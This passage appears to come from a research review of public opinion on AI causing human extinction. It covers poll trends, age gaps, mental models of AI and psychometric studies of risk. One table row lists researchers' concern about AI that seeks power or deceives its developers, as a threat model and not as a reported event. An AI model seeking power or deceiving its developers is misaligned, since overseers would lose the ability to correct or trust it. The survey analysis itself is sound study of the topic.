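Several pollsters have repeated broader questions about AI, which help show whether fear of extinction changes along with general opinion of AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports whether people feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks whether people think AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) includes a similar question about day-to-day life, and YouGov (2026) continues its series on AI's effects on society.

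| Share of Americans | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | – | 34% (December) | 40% (March), 41% (April), 47% (June) | 46% (March–April) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | – | – | 44% (April) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |

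Like the extinction series, Gallup's figures start high, dip and then rise. The table has no 2023 reading for YouGov's question about society, but the negative share rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. It then stopped rising and was 46% in spring 2026, when the positive share was 31%, up from 26% in June 2025.

Pew's figures show no dip, possibly because Pew asks people to compare their concern with their excitement. Someone whose concern halved would give the same answer as before if they were still more concerned than excited, so the question can miss a fall in concern that a direct question would detect.

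Pew's series is more useful for the period before YouGov's began. The share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then jumped to 52% by August 2023. The 2021 question was worded slightly differently (Pew Research Center, 2026), but the wording was the same in December 2022 and August 2023. Between those two surveys, ChatGPT became popular and the two public statements of spring 2023 appeared. The jump supports the suspicion that the first extinction poll was taken when the public was unusually worried, but it can't prove this because Pew didn't ask about extinction.

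Between roughly March and September 2026, concern about extinction seems to have risen while broader opinion of AI changed little. The Quinnipiac University Poll found in September that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March, even though the September poll followed the warnings. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, describes growing alarm.

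These results can all be right. A person who uses a chatbot to plan meals and check homework may become more afraid that a future system will kill everyone without finding the chatbot any less useful. If so, researchers can't use general attitudes to AI as a substitute for questions about extinction. The evidence that the two have diverged is thin, though, because it rests on one question whose answers stayed stable and an estimated national figure.

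### Younger and older people

Pew's steady national figure hides large changes within age groups. The table gives the share of each group who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

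Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the national total barely moved. Both are too large to blame on chance, since Pew's margin of error is 1.8 points for the full sample of 3,488 and about 3.6 for an age group a quarter that size.

Gallup found the same reversal among adults under 30. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. It was ten points below the national figure in 2023 and eight points above it in 2026. Young adults' opinion of AI was already worsening in 2025, when the national figure was at its lowest.

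Expected job losses may be a large part of the reason. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among people 65 and over, it rose only from 58% to 63%.

In 2023, younger adults were more afraid than older adults that AI would cause human extinction. YouGov's second poll that April found 60% of adults under 30 concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. Older people nevertheless seem to have disliked AI more than younger people did. Pew's 2023 survey found them much more likely to be concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

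Part of the age gap in fear of AI extinction has nothing to do with AI, because the young were also far more concerned about the human race ending from any cause, by 62% to 29%. It is unclear whether the gap has since changed, because later results in the series lack a breakdown by age. In August 2025, 21% of adults under 30 and 11% of people aged 65 and over put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. That is again about two to one, but the question was different, so the result can't show whether the gap has changed.

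### Britain and other countries

Few polls outside the United States have tracked this fear over time. In Britain, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported in autumn 2023 that 18% of people thought first of the risk to humanity's survival when AI came up, while half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society. These figures were essentially the same as earlier in the year, even though the second poll came out in the week of the government's AI Safety Summit, when newspapers carried many warnings about the threat to humanity.

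This question measures what comes to mind first, so it could easily miss a change in fear. Someone who thinks of her job first and extinction second gives the same answer whether extinction worries her slightly or a great deal. The result shows only that the summit coverage did not lead more Britons to think of extinction first when asked about AI.

In September 2026, during another week of warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a rise in general worry. That matches the direction of the American data, but worry about AI's impact includes worry about jobs, schools and much else. On 10 September YouGov also asked Britons directly about extinction, in *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), which offered a choice between "realistic" and "unrealistic". The wording differs from the 2023 question, so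 the result can't extend the earlier British series, though it could start a new one. Comparable repeated polls are missing for other countries, which may not have followed the American pattern of a high start, a dip and a rise.

### Did the same people change their minds?

YouGov, Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac report the public's overall answers on different dates. These totals don't show how many individuals changed their minds, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. A 6-point rise might mean that 6% of people became concerned and nobody stopped, or that 20% became concerned and 14% stopped. The first would suggest that fear lasts once people have it, and the second that many people's answers are unstable.

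To tell these apart, researchers need a panel study, which asks the same people the same questions more than once. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania ran one on AI. It surveyed 1,330 adults from a probability panel in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 took part both times.

Between the two waves, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years fell from 41.9% to 39.5%. Among people who took part both times, the average change was a fall of 1.4 points (95% confidence interval −5.1 to +2.3), which is compatible with no change. The panel was able to detect change, since opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by 12.5 points among the same respondents (interval 9.0 to 16.1).

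Following the same people also made the estimate more precise. For the expected impact of AI, the confidence interval was 7.4 points wide when the researchers compared each person's two answers, and 9.6 points wide when they treated the two waves as separate samples. A panel can therefore detect smaller changes than two ordinary polls of the same size.

Many people's answers changed even though the average stayed stable. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match in their relative positions and 0 no relationship. Most people who were pessimistic in the spring were probably still pessimistic in the summer. Of those whose answers changed, some will have changed their minds, while others may have had no firm view and picked a slightly different answer the second time. Two survey waves aren't enough to tell these groups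 apart. With a third, researchers could check whether people kept their new answers or moved back toward their old ones.

Annenberg did not ask about extinction, and because people seem to think about extinction so rarely, their opinions about it may be less stable than their opinions about AI's impact on the country. The second wave also ended on 19 July 2026, about seven weeks before the September warnings. It is therefore unclear whether the apparent rise in fear that year came from people who had never worried or people who had worried in 2023, stopped, and started again.

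## What do people picture when they imagine AI ending humanity, and who worries most?

People have never seen AI cause human extinction, so they can't judge the risk from experience, as they might judge the risk of a crash on a road they drive every day. They rely partly on availability, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A film, a news report or an unsettling chat with a bot can all serve as examples, even though none of them is a case of extinction. People also rely on mental models, the rough causal stories they hold about how something works. A person who pictures AI as a humanoid robot may think that soldiers could defeat it, while someone who pictures a program running on thousands of computers may not see what soldiers could attack.

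### Robots, films and familiar stories

A British survey from before ChatGPT gives the most detailed account of the stories people know. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, surveyed 1,078 people and weighted the answers to represent the UK. It asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% described computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding, and 25% mentioned robots. About 8% expressed anxiety, although the question asked only for a description.

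The survey then presented eight short stories about AI. In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale from concerned to excited, and "likely" means a score of 8 to 10 on a ten-point likelihood scale.

| What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant and replace humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
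| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Lead people to prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The four best-known stories were also the four that the most people thought likely, as the availability heuristic predicts. But the same pattern would appear if journalists and friends simply talked more about things that are likely to happen. Cave and colleagues call the story about powerful computers "Uprising", but the description they showed people includes no revolt or deaths, so the 30% who thought it likely may not have expected a war with machines, let alone extinction.

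Films are an obvious possible source of these pictures. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. That figure doesn't show how the films affected viewers. Even if viewers were more afraid of AI than non-viewers, the films might not be the cause, because people who already find AI frightening may be drawn to films about it. In the British survey, just 14 people mentioned fiction when describing AI, too few for Cave and colleagues to draw a conclusion.

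Men were more likely than women to have heard the Uprising story (48% to 39%). Cave and colleagues suggest that this is because science fiction was long aimed at adolescent boys. If hearing the story caused much of the fear, men should be more worried than women, but later American data don't show that they are.

### What people describe in their own words

In April 2026 YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,184 Americans what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. One in five raised long-term existential risk, the theme people spoke about most negatively. Among 1,263 Britons interviewed the same way, 26% raised safety and catastrophic risk and 32% raised misuse and online harms. One Scottish man compared AI to water, which he enjoys drinking but would not want heading for his house as a tsunami. He pictured the danger as a matter of scale and control rather than malice.

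These shares are well above the 9% of Britons who named AI as a likely cause of extinction in 2024, but the interviews were about AI from the first question. The catastrophic themes also included weapons, and participants had volunteered to talk to an AI, so they don't represent either country.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* has open-ended answers from a better sample. Pew asked the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high for their main reason. The most common was that AI erodes human abilities and connections (27%), followed by misinformation (18%), difficulty in controlling AI (17%) and criminal or other malicious use (11%). About one in ten American adults (17% of 57%) therefore gave control as their main reason for rating the risks as high. Even they may not be picturing a machine that resists its makers. The man Pew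 quotes on control expected society to be too slow to regulate AI.

### Misuse or autonomous machines

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. 52% chose humans using AI and 33% chose autonomous agents. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least a quarter of Americans (73 + 52 − 100) have that concern but worry more about human misuse than about autonomous AI.

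Researchers who write about extinction give autonomous AI a larger role. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divide the causes of AI catastrophe into malicious use, competition that pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AI that people can't control. When Kauk asked language models which of these would be the main cause of extinction or permanent disempowerment, 88% of answers named rogue AI and almost none named malicious use. Here too, the models are probably repeating what people have published.

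The contrast is weaker than it looks, because Kauk asked about extinction and Quinnipiac asked about harm. A person could expect criminals to do most of the harm and still think only a rogue system could kill everyone. Experts also disagree about where the danger lies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One replied that people wrongly trace it to rogue AI when the real source is slow damage to society, such as rising inequality. Another was more worried about unethical corporations than about evil AI.

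Often the public and researchers name the same kind of danger but describe different events.

| Danger | What members of the public describe | What researchers describe |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile machines | Robots, or computers that "take over" | A system whose goals conflict with human survival, with no need for a body or for malice |
| Misuse by humans | Scams, faked voices, crime, weapons | Engineered pathogens, or AI agents that someone releases deliberately |
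| Loss of control | Technology that outruns the law | AI that seeks power or deceives its developers |
| Slow dependence | Laziness, lost skills, weaker relationships | Institutions that rely on AI until people can no longer steer them |

Public and expert accounts differ most on slow dependence on AI. A teacher quoted by Pew Research Center fears that children will lose their curiosity and ability to solve problems. She may be describing an early stage of what researchers call gradual disempowerment, but she doesn't mention anyone dying, so a poll about extinction could miss her worry.

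### Seeing minds in machines

Fictional robots usually have goals, and many have feelings. Psychologists find that people judge minds on two dimensions. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes these as agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). People typically think machines have some agency but almost no experience. Experiments show that a machine with its own aims frightens people only slightly more than one without.

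In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four preregistered experiments in which 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. In the first experiment, some of the 254 participants learned that Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals, and the rest learned that it couldn't. The first group rated Corion's autonomy at 75 on a 100-point scale, and the second rated it at 12. But the groups differed by only 0.28 standard deviations in how harmful they considered AI in general. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the autonomous Corion would see more harm in AI about 58% of the time.

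A second experiment described Corion as able or unable to feel, and the ability to feel raised perceived harm by a similar amount. The last two experiments varied autonomy and feeling separately. Autonomy still raised perceived harm, though in the largest experiment it explained just 0.3% of the variance in people's answers. Feeling no longer had any effect. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people who read only that an AI has feelings assume it is also autonomous and find that threatening. Their second experiment supports this, since participants saw Corion as much more autonomous when it was described as able to feel. Autonomy never changed support for banning advanced AI.

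Surveys also suggest that people can fear AI without thinking it has feelings. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9% of Americans surveyed in 2023 agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. According to *AI and Consciousness* (2026), only around 20% of American adults think sentient AI already exists. But some people who don't think so may expect future systems to have feelings, and participants in the 2023 survey were more concerned about sentient AI than about AI in general.

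Critics of AI journalism often worry that describing AI in human terms makes readers see minds that aren't there. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this with 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Some read an article saying that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", while others read the same article with "the mechanisms behind them" instead. Across articles on language models and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no difference in fear of losing control. For language models alone, it was inconclusive. Participants read the articles in a single sitting, so the study can't show whether years of such language would have an effect. Hou and colleagues also gave articles about catastrophic risks to 97 people, who then described a chatbot in more human terms. Fear may therefore lead people to see minds in machines, as well as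 the reverse.

### Beliefs about the end of the world

Many people's ideas about the end of the world are much older than their ideas about AI. For *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans with a questionnaire they had developed in six pilot studies. They recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. Nearly a third of the sample believed the world would end in their lifetime.

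*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a questionnaire that measures how soon people expect the end of the world, whether they think humans or a divine force will cause it, how much personal control they feel, and whether they think the end will be good or bad. Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random, including technological risks such as unregulated AI. People who expected the end soon saw the risks as more severe and were more supportive of extreme measures, such as martial law. People who expected humans to cause the end also saw the risks as more severe, while those who expected a divine cause were less supportive of extreme measures.

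The links held when the researchers accounted for conservatism, neuroticism and conspiratorial thinking, but they are still correlations. If the five groups were equal in size, only about 280 people read about technology, and AI was just one part of that topic. The study therefore can't show how beliefs about the end of the world affect fear of AI extinction in particular. A general expectation of disaster may still explain part of the age gap in YouGov's 2023 poll, where young people were more afraid of humanity ending from any cause.

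Surprisingly, people who thought the end of the world would be good tolerated more risk but also gave more support to extreme measures against it. Billet told DW that people who believe they have a role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. This explains their tolerance better than their support for measures such as martial law.

### Who worries most

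In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports an attempt by Clearer Thinking to predict people's concern about AI from their personal traits. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 AI issues from 0 to 4. Twelve traits together explained 8% of the variance in people's average ratings. Women and more spiritual people were slightly more concerned. Age, education, income, politics and self-rated knowledge of AI made no notable difference. The 8% is probably too high, because in a sample this size, twelve traits unrelated to concern would explain about 3% on average by chance.

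The average covers deepfakes, scams and AI relationships, so it doesn't measure fear of extinction. The closest item was superintelligence, which the study described as a possible end to all life on earth, and it ranked 13th of the 16. Spirituality was the only trait notably correlated with worry about superintelligence (r = 0.20, or 4% of the variance). Religiosity had no such link. One speculative explanation is that religious people are more likely to expect the end soon, which raises their worry, but also more likely to expect God to cause it, which lowers their worry about AI. Women were not notably more worried than men about superintelligence, so their greater concern about AI overall may not extend to extinction.

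Groups can differ widely in their concern even when group membership explains little of the variance. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of people under 30 and 30% of people over 65 were concerned about AI ending humanity. In a poll with equal numbers from each group, age would still explain only 9% of the variance (0.15² ÷ (0.45 × 0.55)), because people within each group also disagree so much.

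Traits may predict beliefs weakly even when people hold firm views, because those views can come from a conversation or a job and have little to do with age or income. Unstable answers would also weaken prediction, since no trait can predict an answer picked almost at random, but instability is unlikely to be the main reason here. In the Annenberg panel, people's answers about AI's impact on the country correlated at 0.64 over a few months. If the Clearer Thinking ratings were only that stable, the twelve traits would still explain just 12.5% of the stable variation in those ratings (8% ÷ 0.64).

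The more likely explanation is that in October 2025 most Americans had not taken their view of AI from the groups they belong to. Many have done so on climate change, where politics predicts Americans' answers far better than on AI. Beliefs without that group support may be easier to change. Eleven months later, YouGov found liberals and conservatives 17 points apart on whether AI might end humanity.

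## Does AI have the features that make a hazard frightening?

Age, income and other personal traits explain little about who worries about AI. Psychologists who studied fear of older technologies looked at the hazard instead of the person, and asked why the public fears some dangers that kill few people but tolerates others that kill thousands every year. They found that a handful of qualities, such as whether a hazard can kill many people at once, explained much of the difference. If people see those qualities in AI, they may find it frightening even though it has no record of mass deaths.

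### How psychologists map hazards

*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff et al., 1978) introduced the method now called the psychometric paradigm. The 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and judged 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013.

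Some participants judged the risk of dying from each hazard. They gave the least risky hazard a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times the risk of the least risky hazard. Other participants judged benefits in the same way. Everyone then rated all 30 hazards from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. The table gives the average ratings from 2013 for three hazards.

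| Quality (what a high rating means) | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | X-rays | Average of 30 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People face the risk involuntarily | 5.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Death or injury comes later | 4.4 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| People exposed don't know the risk | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Science doesn't know the risk | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Skill or care can prevent death | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
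| The risk is old and familiar | 3.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| It kills many people at once | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| People dread it at a gut level | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| A mishap is certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Perceived risk (least risky item = 10) | 64 | 50 | 20 | 35 |

Many of the nine qualities overlap. In 2013, the average ratings for dread and for fatality had a correlation of 0.75. Factor analysis replaces the overlapping ratings with a few dimensions, each a weighted sum of all nine. The researcher chooses the weights so that the first dimension captures as much of the variation between hazards as possible, and the next captures as much of the remainder as possible.

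A quality's loading is its correlation with a dimension. The sum of its squared loadings is the share of its variation across hazards that the dimensions account for. Gut-level dread had loadings of −0.20 and 0.90, so the two dimensions accounted for 85% of its variation (0.04 + 0.81). For all nine qualities together, they accounted for 84%.

Researchers call the two dimensions unknown risk and dread risk. In Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), unknown risk covers hazards that are new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood, while dread risk covers those that are uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and feared. Lack of control was associated mainly with the unknown qualities in 1978 but with dread in 2013. This makes AI harder to classify, because loss of control is central to the argument about extinction.

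Combining the 2013 ratings with the published loadings puts nuclear power 2.9 standard deviations above the average hazard on dread and about 0.8 above it on unknown risk. Motor vehicles are 0.3 above average on dread and 0.7 below on unknown risk. X-rays are 0.2 below average on dread and about 1 above on unknown risk. Nuclear power and X-rays both expose people to radiation. Participants thought nuclear power was three times as risky even though X-rays score higher on unknown risk, and the obvious explanation is the difference in dread.

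*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein) reports similar results from 95 members of the public who rated the same 30 hazards. Perceived risk correlated 0.68 with dread and 0.71 with the chance that a mishap would be fatal. People also wanted governments to regulate hazards more strictly if they scored higher on the dread dimension. Perceived risk had almost no correlation with familiarity (0.05) or control (−0.07). If AI resembles these hazards, its novelty alone shouldn't make people think it is dangerous.

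The League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while a group of risk experts ranked it 20th and put motor vehicles first. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Rating the Risks* (1979) explains that the experts' judgements closely followed the number of deaths each hazard causes in a year. Members of the public also thought about disasters, and almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous. A method based on annual deaths would miss that fear, and it would miss fear of AI extinction for the same reason.

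### Differences between hazards and differences between people

The correlation of 0.68 compares average ratings of hazards, so it does not show that a person who dreads nuclear power more than her neighbour also thinks it riskier. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg is known for pressing this objection, and Slovic and colleagues' own data support it. Across different people's ratings of the same hazard, the correlation between dread and perceived risk averaged only 0.19. For nuclear power it was 0.24. Dread therefore explained 46% of the differences in perceived risk between hazards (0.68²), but only about 4% of the differences between people (0.19²).

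Slovic and colleagues reply that individual ratings are noisy because people make careless mistakes and use rating scales differently, and that averaging 95 ratings removes most of this noise. They also point out that if everyone dreads nuclear power, dread can't explain why some people think it riskier than others do. Gardner and colleagues deliberately recruited people who disagreed about nuclear power, including environmentalists and nuclear engineers. Among their 367 respondents, they found many of the relationships that researchers had found when comparing hazards.

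Noise can't explain the whole gap, though. If half the variation in each individual rating were noise, which is a generous assumption, the true correlation would be 0.19 ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.38, still far below 0.68. The paradigm may therefore help explain why the public fears AI more than some other technologies, but it is much less likely to explain why Dana puts the chance of extinction at 30% while the driver on the next route puts it at zero.

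Another objection is that dread may result from judging a risk to be high. If a woman dreads nuclear power because she has already decided that it is dangerous, her dread doesn't explain her judgement. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, assume that people first judge whether an AI system threatens them, and then feel fear if they decide it does.

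Some of the qualities that make a hazard frightening describe the hazard rather than the person's feelings, and researchers can vary those in an experiment. Slovic and colleagues proposed inventing hazards whose qualities vary independently and asking people how risky each one is. The experiments about Corion, the imaginary AI assistant, came close to this. They showed that describing an AI system as autonomous makes people see slightly more harm in AI.

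### Why one death can alarm people more than a thousand

A hazard's place on the map also affects how people react to accidents. Nobody died immediately when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, but the accident led to stricter regulation and higher costs for the nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues argue that people took it as evidence that nobody understood reactors well enough to control them. They use the term "signal value" for how much an accident reveals about dangers still to come.

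They tested the idea by asking 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents. In one, a meteorite hit a stadium and killed 4,000 people. In another, a reactor accident killed one person. The women's ratings of grief and suffering followed the number of deaths. But their ratings of how worried they would be and how much effort should go into preventing a repeat depended more on what the accident revealed about future danger.

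In a second study, 78 students rated 30 hazards on how strongly an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning. The ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the dread dimension and 0.71 with the unknown dimension. The two dimensions are nearly uncorrelated, and Slovic and colleagues found that together they had a correlation of 0.92 with the ratings, which means they explained about 84% of the variation.

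Novelty therefore seems to affect how people interpret accidents more than how dangerous they think a hazard is. If the same is true of AI, a minor failure of a new system could alarm people more than a serious computer fault of a familiar kind. News coverage partly determines whether real AI incidents have had this effect.

### Judging risk from a general feeling

The more useful people think a technology is, the less dangerous they tend to think it is, though a technology can easily be both. One explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people base both judgements on an overall good or bad feeling about the technology. Someone who likes AI would then rate its benefits as high and its risks as low.

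This seems to conflict with Fischhoff and colleagues, who found little systematic relationship between the perceived risks and benefits of their 30 hazards. Fox-Glassman and Weber found none. But in these studies some people judged the risks and others judged the benefits. A man who loves motorcycles might rate them as both safe and useful, but he gave only one of those ratings. The pattern is easier to find when the same person makes both judgements.

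*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,100 people in Germany. Each participant rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI raises our standard of living". They rated how likely, risky and useful each development was, and whether it was good or bad overall. People who saw more risk in AI saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64.

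The correlation across statements, rather than across people, was similar (−0.52), but it is weaker evidence for the affect heuristic. The list includes "AI is misused by criminals" and "AI improves our health", and anyone who understands these statements will call the first risky and the second useful, whatever they feel about AI. The correlation across people is more convincing, although it also has other possible explanations. For example, someone who hears that a product is unsafe might conclude that it is useless. An experiment could test the affect heuristic by telling people only about the benefits of an AI system and checking whether they then thought it less risky.

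How people feel about AI in general probably can't fully explain their fear of extinction from it, because that fear seems to have risen in the United States during 2026 while broader opinion of AI barely changed.

### Which frightening qualities do people see in AI?

To place AI extinction on the map, researchers would have to ask people to rate it on the nine qualities. Neither the German survey nor the TAI scale does this. The table shows the closest available measurements and what researchers still have to infer.

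| Quality | Nearest measurement | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Germans leaned towards expecting AI to escape human control within ten years (+18) | Whether people think skill or care could protect them |
| Catastrophe and fatality | Germans leaned against expecting AI to destroy humanity within ten years (−20) | None for extinction, which is catastrophic and fatal by definition |
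| Gut-level dread | Perceived threat from AI in lending, hiring and medicine | Whether people dread extinction |
| Involuntary exposure | People in Cave and colleagues' British survey felt powerless over how AI develops | Whether they think they are exposed to extinction against their will |
| Novelty | None in either study | That AI extinction seems a new kind of danger |
| Delay | Expectations for the next ten years | When people think the harm would come |
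| Knowledge among those exposed | How much people say they know about AI in general | How well they think the public understands the risk of extinction |
| Scientific knowledge | AI researchers' estimates, which vary enormously | Whether the public thinks scientists understand the risk |

Judging by the table, AI extinction would probably have an extreme score on dread, but partly by definition. Anyone who takes the scenario literally has to give it the highest rating for catastrophe and fatality, so the score would be weak evidence of how they feel.

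A rating of gut-level dread would be more informative, and it might be modest, since few people name AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction. People may call AI extinction catastrophic and still be able to think about it calmly. This is quite possible, since in 2013 catastrophe and dread had a correlation of 0.68, meaning each explained less than half of the variation in the other.

The TAI scale gives better evidence about control, though only for everyday uses of AI and not for systems that could kill everyone. Kieslich and colleagues used it to survey 891 Germans about AI in lending, hiring and medicine, asking separately about systems that recognise patterns, predict outcomes, recommend actions and make decisions. In medicine, participants saw little threat in AI that recognised an illness, predicted its course or recommended a treatment, but they were more worried by AI that chose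 the treatment by itself. They also found medical AI less threatening than AI that screened applicants for jobs or loans. The results suggest that people object to AI making the final decision, and that their concern also depends on the setting.

### How people rated the end of humanity

One of the 71 statements in the German survey was that AI "destroys humanity". Its average risk rating was 42, and 27 other statements were rated higher. Participants saw more risk in AI making decisions about hiring and promotion (58) and in AI writing the news by itself (50). About 230 people rated each statement, which gives a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so chance might explain the gap with news writing but not the gap with hiring.

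Perhaps some participants took "risk" to include likelihood and gave a low rating because they didn't expect AI to destroy humanity. They did rate it as unlikely (−20). But likelihood and risk had no significant relationship across all the statements, so participants can't have interpreted "risk" this way as a general rule. Others may have dismissed the statement as science fiction and answered carelessly. The average rating for whether the destruction of humanity would be good or bad was only −43, and the most negative of the six answers scored −100, so many people must have chosen a milder one.

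Brauner and colleagues also calculated how perceived risk and benefit combine into an overall judgement. In the weights they report, a statement's overall value rises by 0.710 points for each extra point of benefit and falls by 0.504 for each extra point of risk. Applied to the destruction of humanity, which had a benefit rating of −29.4 and a risk rating of 42.3, the weights give:

0.710 × (−29.4) − 0.504 × 42.3 ≈ −42

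The actual average was −43. Participants' ratings of the end of humanity therefore follow the same formula as their ratings of AI art or self-driving cars, with no extra penalty for being irreversible. It is hard to believe that this is their considered view. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures quick reactions rather than careful assessments.

The formula explains 96.4% of the variation in overall value between statements, but this is not very impressive because calling something useful and low in risk is already close to calling it good. The larger weight on benefit is more interesting, because it suggests that people's opinion of AI depends more on what it can do for them than on its dangers. That balance may not be universal. In Brauner, Glawe and colleagues' *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), 60 Chinese participants gave risk and benefit almost equal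 weight, while 52 Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk. Both samples were small and made up of people who were easy to recruit.

For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues gave the 71 statements to 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany, and compared their answers with the public's.

| "AI destroys humanity" within ten years | Public | AI academics |
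|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | −20 | −76 |
| Risk | 42 | 31 |
| Benefit | −29 | −76 |
| Overall value | −43 | −81 |

The academics thought this outcome much worse than the public did, but also much less likely. Only about 25 of them rated each statement, so their averages have a margin of error of around 25 points. The gap in likelihood is far too large to be chance, but the gap in risk could be. Their answers are also compatible with the median estimate of 5% in Grace and colleagues' survey. The survey question had no time limit, and a researcher can consider extinction a serious possibility without expecting it within ten years.

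Across all 71 statements, the academics saw less risk and more benefit than the public. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk in their overall judgements, compared with twice as much in the public's. Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may make the academics less sensitive to risk. But people who think AI is useful and safe are more likely to choose a career in it, and a single survey can't separate these explanations.

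### Does familiarity calm people?

Brauner and colleagues suggest that teaching people more about AI could ease their worries. The older research gives only limited support for this. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people gave better-known hazards higher risk scores, once dread was taken into account. Everybody knows about smoking and handguns, for example, and many people consider them very dangerous.

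Nuclear power shows what can happen as a technology becomes more familiar. In 1978 it was extreme on both dimensions. By 2013 it had fallen to tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk, but Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants still thought it riskier than anything except handguns. Familiarity may do more to make people accept risks than to make them think the risks are smaller. The share of judgements that a hazard should be safer fell from 50% in 1978 to 26% in 2013. Familiarity may not explain that fall, though, because the two groups of participants were very different and many of the hazards really had become safer.

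Whether people who are more familiar with AI fear it less seems to depend on what they are asked. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of Americans who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all Americans. But in its December 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all Americans.

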